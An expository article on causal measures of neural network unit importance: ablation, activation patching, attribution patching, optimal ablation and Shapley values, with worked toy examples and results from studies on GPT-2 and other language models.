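# Cheaper causal measures of a neural network unit's importance than ablating units one by one

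## What does ablating a unit measure, and why can it not be done for every unit?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long sequence of simple numerical steps, arranged in layers. Training sets the numbers that govern those steps, but nobody specifies what each step is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by tracing the network's behaviour to its internal parts. In ablation, one of the field's basic experiments, a researcher overwrites the value that one internal part has produced, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much the output changes.

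A unit is any internal part of a network whose value a researcher can read and overwrite. It is usually a single neuron, which produces one number. Sometimes it is an attention head, which produces a vector (a list of numbers). Attention heads are larger parts of transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and they carry information from earlier words to later ones. A unit's value on a particular input is its activation. In a language model, a unit has a separate activation for each token (a word or piece of a word), because the network repeats the same steps for each one.

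A forward pass runs the network once from input to output. A language model outputs a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. A backward pass starts from one chosen number at the output and works back through the layers, computing a gradient for each activation, which is how fast the chosen number would change if that activation changed slightly. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every unit in the network, because each layer's gradients are computed from those of the layer after it.

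### The tasks and the output metric

To measure an effect, a researcher needs a behaviour and a number that quantifies it. Many studies use small tasks with a clear right answer, the best known being indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied IOI in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary".

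The output metric is the single number read from the model's output. For IOI it is usually the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both logits equally, such as evidence that a name should come next, cancels out. Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

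Most experiments also need a contrasting prompt, a second input that resembles the first but lacks the information under study. Wang and colleagues kept the sentence but replaced its names with three unrelated random ones. The grammar stays the same, but no name occurs twice, so the sentence no longer has a single plausible answer. Any difference in a unit's activation between the two prompts comes from the names and their arrangement.

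Two other tasks recur in this literature. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) introduced Greater-Than in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a two-digit number above 32. In factual completion, the model supplies a fact, such as the capital of France. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the natural contrasting prompt for this example, which asks for the capital of Italy.

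### The exact effect of one unit

Write M for the output metric, seen as a function of one unit's activation while the input and the rest of the model stay fixed. Let a be the activation that the unit takes by itself, and δ the change that the researcher writes in. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, define the true effect as

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

The quantities a and δ are numbers for a neuron and vectors for an attention head, but Δ is always a single number in the units of the output metric. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the ordinary run and 2.1 after the replacement. Then Δ is −1.4, which is negative because the unit's own activation had been raising the logit difference in favour of the right name.

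The same quantity has a standard form in the mathematics of causation. With x for the prompt, x′ for the contrasting prompt and u(x′) for the activation of unit u on the contrasting prompt, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write what amounts to

Δ = M(x | do(u ← u(x′))) − M(x),

where M now stands for the metric as a function of the whole prompt. The "do" marks a value that the experimenter has forced on the unit. Without it the expression would describe inputs on which the unit happens to take that value, and those inputs may differ in many other ways. To score a unit for a task as a whole, Kramár and colleagues average Δ over many prompt pairs and keep its absolute size. Signs need some care when comparing papers. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field, subtract in the opposite order in their formula, so that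 a helpful unit comes out positive.

Ablation and activation patching both fit this definition but differ in the value they substitute. In ablation, the replacement is meant to be uninformative. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, lists several common choices, including zero, the unit's average over a set of inputs, its original value with random noise added, and its value on a different input. Activation patching uses the last of these, with the other input deliberately chosen as the contrasting half of a prompt pair.

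The two procedures measure different things, so a score means little unless one knows which replacement value produced it. In the France and Italy example, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, patching shows which units matter for "Paris" as against "Rome". It does not detect whatever makes the answer a city at all, because both prompts share that. Setting a unit to zero removes the shared part too, and possibly more than the researcher intended. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a unit's average output as a constant, so they used averages over the random-name sentences instead.

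### Total and direct effects

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Later layers take this sum as input, and the last step converts it into logits. A unit's direct effect on the output comes from its contribution that stays in the sum until the end, while its indirect effect comes from changing what later units compute. The exact effect defined above is a total effect, which includes both, because the researcher recomputes everything after the replaced unit.

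Wang and colleagues devised path patching to measure a head's direct effect separately. They changed a head's output only along routes to the logits that bypass all other attention heads, and recorded the change in logit difference. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them, which the researchers called name mover heads, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output, so patching them sharply lowered the logit difference. Patching two others raised it, because those heads were pushing the output away from the right answer.

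The same study shows why total and direct effects can differ. It found backup name mover heads, which take over the copying only when the researcher has disabled the regular ones. When a regular head is ablated, the backups partly compensate, so the total effect understates the head's direct contribution. Two of the neurons that Kramár and colleagues examined had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which suggests that their direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled.

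"Total effect" can refer to two different interventions. In causal mediation analysis, the framework that Mueller and colleagues adopt, it means the effect of swapping the entire input, and a unit's "indirect effect" is the influence of the input that passes through that unit. Their indirect effect is the same as the total effect of replacing the unit.

### Why researchers treat ablation as the reference test

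Ablation comes from neuroscience, where researchers in a lesion study examine damage to a region of the brain and, if a behaviour suffers, infer that the region helps produce it. *Causal Abstraction* presents ablation as the same kind of intervention on a network. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, note that silencing a single neuron in a living brain is technically difficult, but an experimenter can silence any neuron in an artificial network and record exactly how every other one responds.

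The alternative to ablation was to infer a neuron's function from what it responds to. For instance, a neuron that fires mostly for one class of image has high class selectivity, which could be taken as evidence that the network uses it to recognise that class. Morcos and Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, objected that such claims often cannot be falsified. They compared a series of hypotheses. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of network function is too vague to refute. The prediction that selective neurons exist can be refuted, but confirming it would reveal little about what they do. Of these hypotheses, only the prediction that ablating selective neurons will lower the network's accuracy makes a causal claim that a definite experiment could refute.

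Selectivity takes much less computation to measure than the effect of an ablation, but several experiments show it is a poor replacement. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues found a "sentiment neuron" in a text-prediction network, whose activity tracked whether a passage was positive or negative. Morcos and Leavitt report that when Donnelly and Roegiest ablated it, the network's ability to detect sentiment hardly changed. For image classifiers, Barrett and colleagues describe ablation experiments in which a neuron's class selectivity had little relationship to the accuracy lost without it. Selectivity did correlate with the neuron's largest accuracy loss on any single class, but only weakly, with a magnitude of about 0.22.

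Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that ablation tests a network that was trained with the unit present, so it cannot show whether the network needed to develop such a unit in the first place. To study that question, they trained networks under a penalty on class selectivity, and in one image classifier they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy. They also warn that if several units carry the same information, removing any one of them changes little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the information is unimportant.

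Both objections concern what one may conclude from the number, which is still the measured result of a stated intervention. They apply equally to any method that reproduces the number with less compute. Zhang and Wang can therefore call activation patching the "gold-standard" causal test while building an approximation to it. Wherever the approximation looks doubtful, a researcher can run the intervention and compare the results.

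### What it costs

The exact effect of each unit takes its own forward pass, so a complete survey needs

runs = units × prompts,

plus one ordinary run per prompt for comparison. For the attention heads of GPT-2 small this is a modest job. The 2024 version of the survey by Mueller and colleagues remarks that interventions on neurons and heads became popular around 2020, just as language models began to grow enormously, and the growth made such experiments much harder.

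Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed the exhaustive procedure on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters and 42 layers. Patching the 14,336 neurons in one layer one at a time took between 53 and 125 seconds per prompt, depending on the task, while a gradient-based estimate for all of them took about 0.3 seconds. At the same rate, patching every neuron in the model would take between 37 and 88 minutes for one prompt, and between two and a half and six days for a hundred prompts.

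That calculation counts each neuron once per prompt. A researcher who also wants to know at which token a neuron matters has to test it at every token, which multiplies the number of runs by the length of the prompt. Kramár and colleagues report that Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model from 2022, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 2.6 million neurons at 1,024 positions each. At a thousand runs per second, testing them all would take a month for one prompt and more than eight years for a hundred.

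| What is tested | Units | Runs for 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, attention heads | 144 | 14,400 |
| Gemma-2-9B, neurons in one layer | 14,336 | 1.4 million |
| Gemma-2-9B, neurons in all layers | about 602,000 | 60 million |
| Chinchilla 70B, neurons at each of 1,024 positions | 2.7 billion | 270 billion |

Most of those runs would show almost no effect. Kramár and colleagues note that in many case studies a small part of the model drives the behaviour, and the IOI explanation of Wang and colleagues involves 26 of 144 heads. But nobody knows beforehand which units matter, and the history of selectivity suggests that inspecting units is an unreliable way to guess.

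Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate every unit's effect without running separate passes for each unit. Two forward passes, one on each prompt of a pair, give δ for every unit, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Multiplying a unit's δ by its gradient gives the estimate of its effect. For Chinchilla, this would take three passes instead of 2.7 billion.

A gradient-based estimate can differ from the effect that ablation would measure. In their 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues note that many gradient-based methods give only a first-order approximation. These methods assume that the output keeps changing at the rate it has at the starting point, but that rate may change when the intervention is large, so the approximation is sometimes poor. Methods that intervene on the network have a different weakness. Replacing a value can put the model in a state unlike any that occurred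 in training, where it may behave oddly. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that "developing efficient and accurate attribution methods thus remains an open problem".

Elsewhere in the same review, they describe attribution patching and related methods as faster alternatives that work well in practice. The two judgements are compatible, because a method can rank most units sensibly and still be badly wrong about a few important ones. Zhang and Wang turn the general complaint into practical questions. They ask when the gradient estimate is reliable for a given unit, how large its error can be, and how to correct it.

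## What must a cheaper measure keep from ablation?

Before judging the accuracy of a measure that takes less compute than ablation, we need to know what it should have in common with an ablation result. The literature has no settled list of requirements. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), a survey, compares methods by seven attributes, including how well a method scales, whether it needs labelled data and whether its results connect to the model's prediction. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) proposes five postulates for the strength of a causal link, but adds that a reasonable measure need not satisfy all of them. The three criteria below (locality, clarity and well-posedness) are also only a way of judging measures. They are the features that make the exact effect of one unit useful, and each comes with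 a test that a proposed measure can pass or fail.

### Locality, clarity and well-posedness

A measure has locality if a unit's score refers to that unit alone, on a stated input, while all other units respond as they normally would. To test for it, change something that should be irrelevant and compute the score again. Adding prompts to the dataset, or adding units to the list of those under study, should not alter the score of this unit on this prompt. Single-unit ablation passes, because the result depends only on the model, the prompt, the unit, the replacement value and the output metric. Class selectivity fails, because it shifts whenever a researcher adds a class to the comparison. Direct effects from path patching fail too, because the other attention heads cannot respond. (Janzing and colleagues use the word "locality" differently. They mean that the strength of a link should depend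 only on how the affected variable responds to its direct causes and how those causes vary together.)

A measure has clarity if its score gives the signed change that a specific intervention would cause in the output metric, in that metric's units. For example, a score might mean that setting a unit to a particular value on a particular prompt changes the logit difference by −1.4. A researcher can check this by running the intervention. A measure can have clarity without being accurate. If attribution patching gives −1.4 for a unit whose exact effect is −0.6, the estimate is wrong by 0.8 logits. This error can be measured only because both numbers refer to the same intervention.

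A unit's raw activation fails this test. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) point out that a ReLU neuron, which outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, never has a negative activation, even though it may push the prediction up or down. Information measures, which are in bits, also fail. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2019) give the example of a lottery. Winning has a large average effect on monthly spending, measured in dollars. But the mutual information between winning and spending, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, is close to zero bits, because almost nobody wins and there is hardly any uncertainty to reduce. Similarly, a neuron that is active on one prompt in a million could decide the answer to that prompt and still share almost no information with the model's outputs overall.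 Schamberg and colleagues note, however, that information measures have the advantage of detecting changes in the spread of outcomes even when the average stays the same.

A measure is well-posed if its definition is complete enough that two people working from it would get the same number, and if that number would barely change with a fresh sample of prompts, a different numerical precision or slightly different settings. The term comes from mathematics, where a well-posed problem has exactly one solution, which varies continuously with the conditions. Ablation meets the first requirement once the researcher has stated the replacement value, because a causal model without loops has exactly one solution, as *Causal Abstraction* notes, and fixing one unit's value adds no loop.

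The second part is harder, and even exact ablation can fail it. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ablated single neurons in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured how much worse the model became at predicting its own reasoning text. The median change in loss was 0.000024, whereas a meaningless perturbation the size of a rounding error changed the loss by about 0.0001. When Mishra scored the neurons on two separate halves of the data, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.059 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), compared with 0.781 for groups of 100 neurons. A typical single neuron in that experiment therefore has no reproducible effect for a cheaper measure to approximate.

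A score may also vary between prompts because the unit matters more on some than on others. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, note that a causal effect has a unique value once the input and its contrasting input are fixed. Across prompts for the same task, however, the exact effects of individual connections in GPT-2 small had a standard deviation of about half their mean. For a gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added noise to the real variation. An average over prompts is well-defined only if the researcher reports which prompts went into it and how much it changes with different prompts. Méloux and colleagues recommend checking how much it changes across at least 100 resampled versions of the dataset.

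### Why the measure has to be causal

Selectivity, decodability and information content all take little compute, because a researcher can calculate them from recorded activations without intervening on the network. None of them has clarity, but a measure of something other than ablation effects could still track those effects closely enough to be useful. Selectivity tracked them only weakly in the experiments described earlier. Other researchers have tested decodability and information content.

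Decodability is how well a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations of some units, can read off a property such as the class of an image. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared decodability with ablation in four image classifiers. They used 2,500 images from 50 classes for AlexNet and eight classes for the other three networks. They sorted the units of each layer into a four-by-four grid by how selective the units were for a class and how active they were overall, with the same number of units in every cell. For each cell, they trained a probe on the units, then set the same units to zero and counted how many places the right class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

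The probes did well on units that responded strongly to the class, and also on units that responded more to everything else, because low activity in those units is informative too. Ablating most of these groups had little effect. In all four networks, the largest deficit came from ablating the group whose units were both the most selective and the most active. In one AlexNet layer, ablating that group lowered the correct answer's rank by nearly 300 places for pictures of bookcases. In two of the networks, ablating other groups also caused deficits. A successful probe shows that a group of units carries information, but not whether later layers use it.

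Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, tested information content more directly. They trained dozens of small image classifiers in each setting and ablated neurons cumulatively, in order of three quantities: entropy (how much a neuron's output varies), mutual information with the correct class, and an information-theoretic version of class selectivity. For classifiers of handwritten digits, they first ranked all of a network's neurons together. Removing the neurons with the lowest entropy or mutual information did more harm than removing neurons at random, the opposite of what should happen if these quantities measured importance. The difference was large in networks trained with dropout, a technique that silences random neurons during training.

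This happened because neurons in the second layer had higher mutual information than those in the first, but many of them were redundant. The neurons with low scores therefore tended to be first-layer neurons that everything later depended on. Within a single layer, mutual information and selectivity tracked importance, at least in networks of ReLU neurons. The relationship was weak in networks with a different type of neuron or trained with batch normalisation. So information content may help narrow a search within one layer of a suitable network, but it cannot rank the units of a whole model.

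Amjad and colleagues also give a case in which mutual information fails completely as a measure of importance. Two neurons each output 0 or 1, and the class is 1 when exactly one of them is active. Each neuron alone can have zero mutual information with the class, but changing an active neuron's output to 0 always flips the answer.

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) gave five Qwen and Gemma models a record containing a domain name and an IP address, and asked for one of the two. They first used causal tests to select one to nine attention heads per model. They then ranked the single dimensions of those heads' outputs, which they call "neurons", in two ways. The causal ranking used the drop in the log-probability of the right answer when they set a neuron to zero. The other ranking used information gain, which is how much a neuron's activation,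 sorted into eight bins, reduces uncertainty about whether the prompt was a retrieval question or an ordinary one.

The two rankings put the same neuron first in only one of the five models. In three others, the top neurons were different dimensions of the same head, and in the fifth they were in different heads. In one of the three models with matching heads, the heads had to match because only one had passed the selection. The comparison uses one run per model and covers only the top neuron, so it does not show how well the rest of the rankings agree.

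Dhamdhere and colleagues compared a correlational measure with one that uses gradients, testing both against ablation of filters in an image classifier. A filter is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. For 100 images, they took the ten filters that a measure ranked highest and compared the measure's scores with the drop in the predicted class's score when they silenced each filter. Raw activation, the correlational measure, had a correlation of 0.07 with the ablation results, and activation multiplied by gradient had a correlation of 0.92. The gradient measures how the output responds when the unit changes, which correlational measures leave out.

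### Two networks in which single ablations do not add up

Even the exact effect of ablating one unit leaves out how that unit interacts with others. Suppose the output metric M of two small networks depends on two units, a and b, which both have activation 1 on the prompt and are replaced with zero when ablated. In one network M = min(1, a + b), so either unit is enough to produce the full output, while in the other M = ab, so the output requires both. The drops below are −Δ in the earlier notation, so helpful units score positive.

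| | M = min(1, a + b) | M = ab |
|---|---|---|
| M with both units at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M with only a set to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| M with only b set to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| M with both set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drops from single ablations | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Sum of the single drops | 0 | 2 |
| Drop from ablating both | 1 | 1 |

The total change is 1 in both networks, while the single drops add up to 0 in one and 2 in the other. Ablation therefore lacks completeness, the property that all units' scores add up to the total change in output. An interaction between the units accounts for the gap:

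drop from both = drop from a + drop from b + interaction.

The interaction is +1 for min(1, a + b), where the units are redundant, and −1 for ab, where they are jointly necessary.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares redundant units to two rocks thrown at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so removing just one makes no difference. Philosophers call this overdetermination. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), the outcome would be the same without one of the causes, "even though both played a causal role". The scores of 0 and 0 are still correct, because ablating either unit alone leaves M at 1. Trained models also contain redundancy, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

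The scores of units in different layers may not add up to the total effect, even if every step is linear. If unit a passes its value to unit b, which passes it to the output, ablating either unit removes the whole effect, so adding their scores counts it twice. Completeness is therefore a sensible requirement only within a single layer.

### Should the scores add up to the total?

Completeness comes from research on attribution, which divides a network's prediction among its input features. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) relied on axioms because they found that experiments could not distinguish a bad attribution method from odd behaviour by the network. Their axioms also apply to units if we treat one layer's activations as the inputs to the rest of the network. We can then use the definition of single-unit ablation to determine whether it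 satisfies each axiom.

| Axiom | Requirement | Single-unit ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If only one unit differs from its replacement value, and the output changes, that unit's score is not zero | satisfies |
| Dummy | A unit on which the output does not depend scores zero | satisfies |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function give the same scores | satisfies |
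| Linearity | If the output is a weighted sum of two functions, the scores are the same weighted sum | satisfies |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable units with equal activations and equal replacement values score the same | satisfies |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the total change in output | fails |

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness lets each score stand for a portion of the change in output, because the scores together account for all of it. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". Sundararajan and colleagues consider it most valuable where people use the output as a number, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. Completeness also rules out scoring two units 0 each when together they produce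 the whole output.

Shapley values, an idea from cooperative game theory, add up to the correct total. To compute them, researchers start with every unit at its replacement value, switch the units to their actual activations one at a time, and credit each unit with the change in output when it is switched. A unit's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With more than a few units there are too many orders to try, so they sample them. With min(1, a + b), the unit switched first gets 1 and the other gets 0. With ab, the credits are reversed, so each unit's average is ½ in both networks.

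Equal sharing thus gives redundant units the same score as jointly necessary ones. For two units, the Shapley value is the drop from a single ablation plus half the interaction, which is 0 + ½ = ½ in the redundant network and 1 − ½ = ½ in the network that needs both units. Shapley values also fail the locality test. If a researcher leaves b out of the units under study and keeps it at 1, the score of a changes from ½ to 0 in the redundant network and from ½ to 1 in the other.

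Completeness does not settle what the scores should be, either. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the minimum of two inputs with values 1 and 3, using zero as the baseline. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. It gives the smaller input a score of 1 and the larger a score of 0, while Shapley values give each input ½. Both pairs of scores add up to the total, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them "somewhat subjective". Setting either input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so ablating the inputs one at a time gives each a score of 1. The larger input's score of 0 under integrated gradients is therefore consistent with completeness but wrong as a prediction of what ablating that input would do.

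The experiment by Dhamdhere and colleagues shows the same tension in a real network. Their measure, conductance, is complete and extends integrated gradients to units inside the network. Its correlation with single ablations was 0.79, lower than the 0.92 for activation times gradient, which is not complete. They regard this comparison as biased towards activation times gradient because they ablated the filters one at a time, but it is the right comparison for anyone who wants a substitute for single-unit ablation. Conductance did better when they used each measure to choose ten filters from which to classify new images. Accuracy over four sets of classes averaged 82% with conductance and 76% with activation times gradient.

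When units interact, a measure cannot both satisfy completeness and match single-unit ablation. The effect of ablating units together can differ greatly from the sum of their single effects. Mishra compared the two for groups of 100 neurons. The sum was negative in all 50 groups tested, but the joint effect was positive in 90% of them. Mishra attributes this to cancellation between neurons, but most of the single effects were smaller than the rounding error, so accumulated noise may explain part of the difference.

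For claims about several units, researchers can run further interventions instead of forcing the single-unit scores to add up. Mueller recommends injecting a high activation into a unit when it is inactive, as well as ablating it when it is active. In the toy networks, starting with both units at 0 and setting one to 1 raises M by 1 in the redundant network and leaves it unchanged in the other, the reverse of the ablation results. Each Shapley value of ½ is the average of the injection and ablation effects, so reporting the two effects separately preserves the difference between the networks that the average hides.

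*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a stricter standard for components of a model's weights. Ideally, ablating any combination of the components marked as unimportant should leave the output unchanged. Marking both a and b as unimportant in the redundant network fails, because removing the pair takes M from 1 to 0. Marking either one alone as important passes. The standard therefore ensures that the important units are enough to produce the output, but it does not determine which of two interchangeable units should be on the list.

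## When is the effect of ablating one unit well defined?

The exact effect of ablating a unit has one value once a researcher fixes the model, the prompt, the output metric and the replacement value. Researchers disagree most about the replacement value, and two reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same unit. Even with all four fixed, later units may compensate for the ablation, or the effect may be too small to distinguish from rounding error. Measures that need less compute have the same problems because they estimate the same quantity.

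### Five replacement values

Zero ablation replaces the unit's activation with 0, mean ablation with its average over a reference set of prompts, and activation patching with its value on a contrasting prompt. Resample ablation uses the unit's value on another prompt drawn at random from the same task. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) adds optimal ablation, which uses the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to those of the intact model, on average over the task.

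A small example shows how far these can differ. Suppose a unit has activation 1 on half of a task's prompts and 3 on the other half, and the output metric is M = (a − 2)², where a is the unit's activation. Then M is 1 on every prompt, so switching the unit between its two normal values doesn't change M.

| Replacement | Value written in | Change in M | What the result answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | +3 | What happens if the unit is silent? |
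| Mean | 2 | −1 | What happens if the unit always has its average activation? |
| Resample | 1 or 3 | 0 | What happens if the activation comes from a random prompt of the same task? |
| Patch | 1 or 3 | 0 | What happens if the activation comes from the contrasting prompt? |
| Optimal | 1 or 3 | 0 | How well can the model do if the unit has to be constant? |

Zero and mean ablation both produce an effect, with opposite signs, because they set the unit to activations that never occur in normal operation. Optimal ablation has two equally good constants here. The lowest achievable loss is always a single number, but when several constants achieve it, the effect on an individual prompt could depend on which one the researcher uses.

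Resample ablation is random, so a score needs an average over several draws. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole layers of a language model using activations from 15 alternative prompts each time, and the effect still varied substantially from one prompt to another. Averaging the effects of many resamples also differs from mean ablation. In the example, the average effect is 0, while mean ablation gives −1. Attribution patching gives the same estimate for both, because the average change in activation over many resamples equals the change made by mean ablation.

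### The off-distribution objection

The usual objection to ablation is that a replacement can put the network in a state it never reached in training, where the output may change for reasons unrelated to what the unit does. Li and Janson make this more precise by distinguishing two ways a replacement can harm performance. In deletion, later layers lose the information the unit carried about the prompt. In spoofing, the replacement introduces false information. The model may then process the prompt as if it were a different one, or the false information may conflict with what other units carry and produce abnormal activations in later layers.

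The same objection applies to resampled and patched values. Each value is normal for the unit, but it may never occur together with the other units' activations on this prompt. A well-matched contrasting prompt reduces the conflict because it shares most of its words with the original, and Li and Janson consider this the main reason patching is so widely used. However, someone has to devise the prompt pairs for each task, and many behaviours may have no suitable pair.

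Optimal ablation is their attempt to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. They call an ablation total if the replacement value does not depend on the prompt. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are all total. Patching is only partial, since a contrasting prompt that shares words with the original passes on some information about it. For a constant c, let

g(c) = the average, over prompts, of the difference between the model's predictions with the unit set to c and its normal predictions.

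The optimal constant a* is the value of c that minimizes g(c). Li and Janson prove that no total ablation has a lower average loss than g(a*). A total ablation draws its replacement from a distribution that is the same for every prompt, so its average loss is an average of g(c) over those draws, which cannot be lower than the minimum of g. Since a* already removes all the information that the unit carried about the prompt, they attribute any loss above g(a*) under another total ablation to spoofing.

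They tested optimal ablation on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, ablating attention heads and MLP blocks. (MLP layers alternate with attention layers in a transformer and contain its neurons.) For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of the loss under resampling and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. If the rest of the loss is spoofing, then about nine tenths of a typical component's loss under zero ablation was unrelated to the information it carried.

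The loss under optimal ablation was 89% of the loss under patching, and the two methods ranked the components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The correlation with patching was about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and only 0.59 for zero ablation.

The replacement value can also affect where a function appears to be located. Li and Janson repeated a well-known experiment on how GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, recalls facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The experimenter hides the subject of the prompt, restores the original activations in a few layers, and records how much of the right answer's probability returns. The original experiment hid the subject by adding random noise. With noise, restoring five consecutive attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20% of the probability. When Li and Janson hid the subject with an optimal constant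 instead, recall looked concentrated in a few layers rather than spread out. Restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 43%, while average recovery for groups centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%.

Li and Janson found a similar difference for the circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand for indirect object identification. They ablated everything outside the circuit and compared the loss with that of circuits found by an automatic search. Under mean, resample and patching ablation, the search found smaller circuits with losses about 85% lower than that of the hand-made one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better. They conclude that spoofing had made the hand-made circuit look worse than it was. Alternatively, constants tuned to the task may partly make up for components missing from the circuit.

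Optimal ablation takes more computation than ordinary ablation because it requires gradient descent to find a* for each unit. The score is also an average over a task and is never negative, so it does not show whether the unit favours the right answer or the wrong one. A researcher could set the unit to a* on one prompt and record the signed change in the logit difference, but the proposition does not apply to that number.

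Li and Janson define a component's importance by how well the model could perform without it. This is a good measure of the information a unit carries, but it misses a unit whose activation hardly varies and which later layers need, because a constant can replace that unit perfectly. An engineer who wants to delete the unit altogether needs to know the effect of zero ablation. The replacement value should therefore depend on the question being asked, and a study from November 2026 shows how much this choice can matter.

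### Twelve neurons and all their subsets

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire (October 2026), argues that researchers had been too pessimistic about individual neurons. It estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In one demonstration, the model answers a riddle about *The Lion King* whose correct answer is Scar. Removing a group of 18 neurons made the model answer "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. When 18 random neurons from the same layers were removed instead, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

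Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons in such a group are necessary and whether other neurons could do the same. Yavuz chose new groups of 12 neurons in smaller models instead of testing the original 18. A group of 12 has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one. Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

The first study used Qwen3-0.6B and ten two-option questions about capital cities. The output metric was the margin, the logit of the right option's letter minus the logit of the wrong option's letter. Yavuz measured the effect of zeroing each neuron in two layers, kept the six with the largest effects, and added the next six according to a gradient estimate. Zeroing all twelve lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it.

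The summed single-neuron effects predicted the effects of the subsets almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). The same twelve neurons lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. One neuron had the strongest effect on every question, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options.

When Yavuz replaced the twelve activations with those from other capital questions, however, the margin changed by about 1% or less. Mean ablation also had almost no effect. The activations had a median size of 2.53, but a neuron typically differed from its average on the other questions by only 0.12, so zeroing it changed its activation about twenty times as much as resampling did. The answer depended on a nearly constant signal, as Wang and colleagues had suspected when they found zero ablation noisy in GPT-2.

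Both measurements are correct. Zeroing shows that the model needs these neurons to be active, and resampling shows that their activations carry little or no information about the particular question. The zeroing result would mislead a researcher looking for where the model stores the capital of France, and the resampling result would mislead an engineer deciding whether to delete the neurons. A comparison with random neurons, the only control in many studies, could not have revealed the difference.

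Yavuz's second study used questions that require two facts, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Answering it requires identifying Simba, the bridge, before Scar, the answer. The replacement activations came from a simpler question whose answer is the bridge. Yavuz wrote 20 two-fact questions and tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, each on the 10 or 11 questions it could answer reliably. The margin was now the answer's logit minus the bridge's.

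Patching twelve neurons made the bridge more likely than the answer in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Patching twelve random neurons never had this effect. The replacement value again affected the result. Patching typically raised the bridge's logit by 4.1 and lowered the answer's by 3.7, while zeroing a separately chosen group raised the bridge's by 2.7 and lowered the answer's by 5.4.

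Unlike the neurons in the first study, these were sensitive to resampling. Patching in activations from an unrelated two-fact question removed 85% to 92% of the typical margin. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the answer and did not require activations that pointed to the right bridge.

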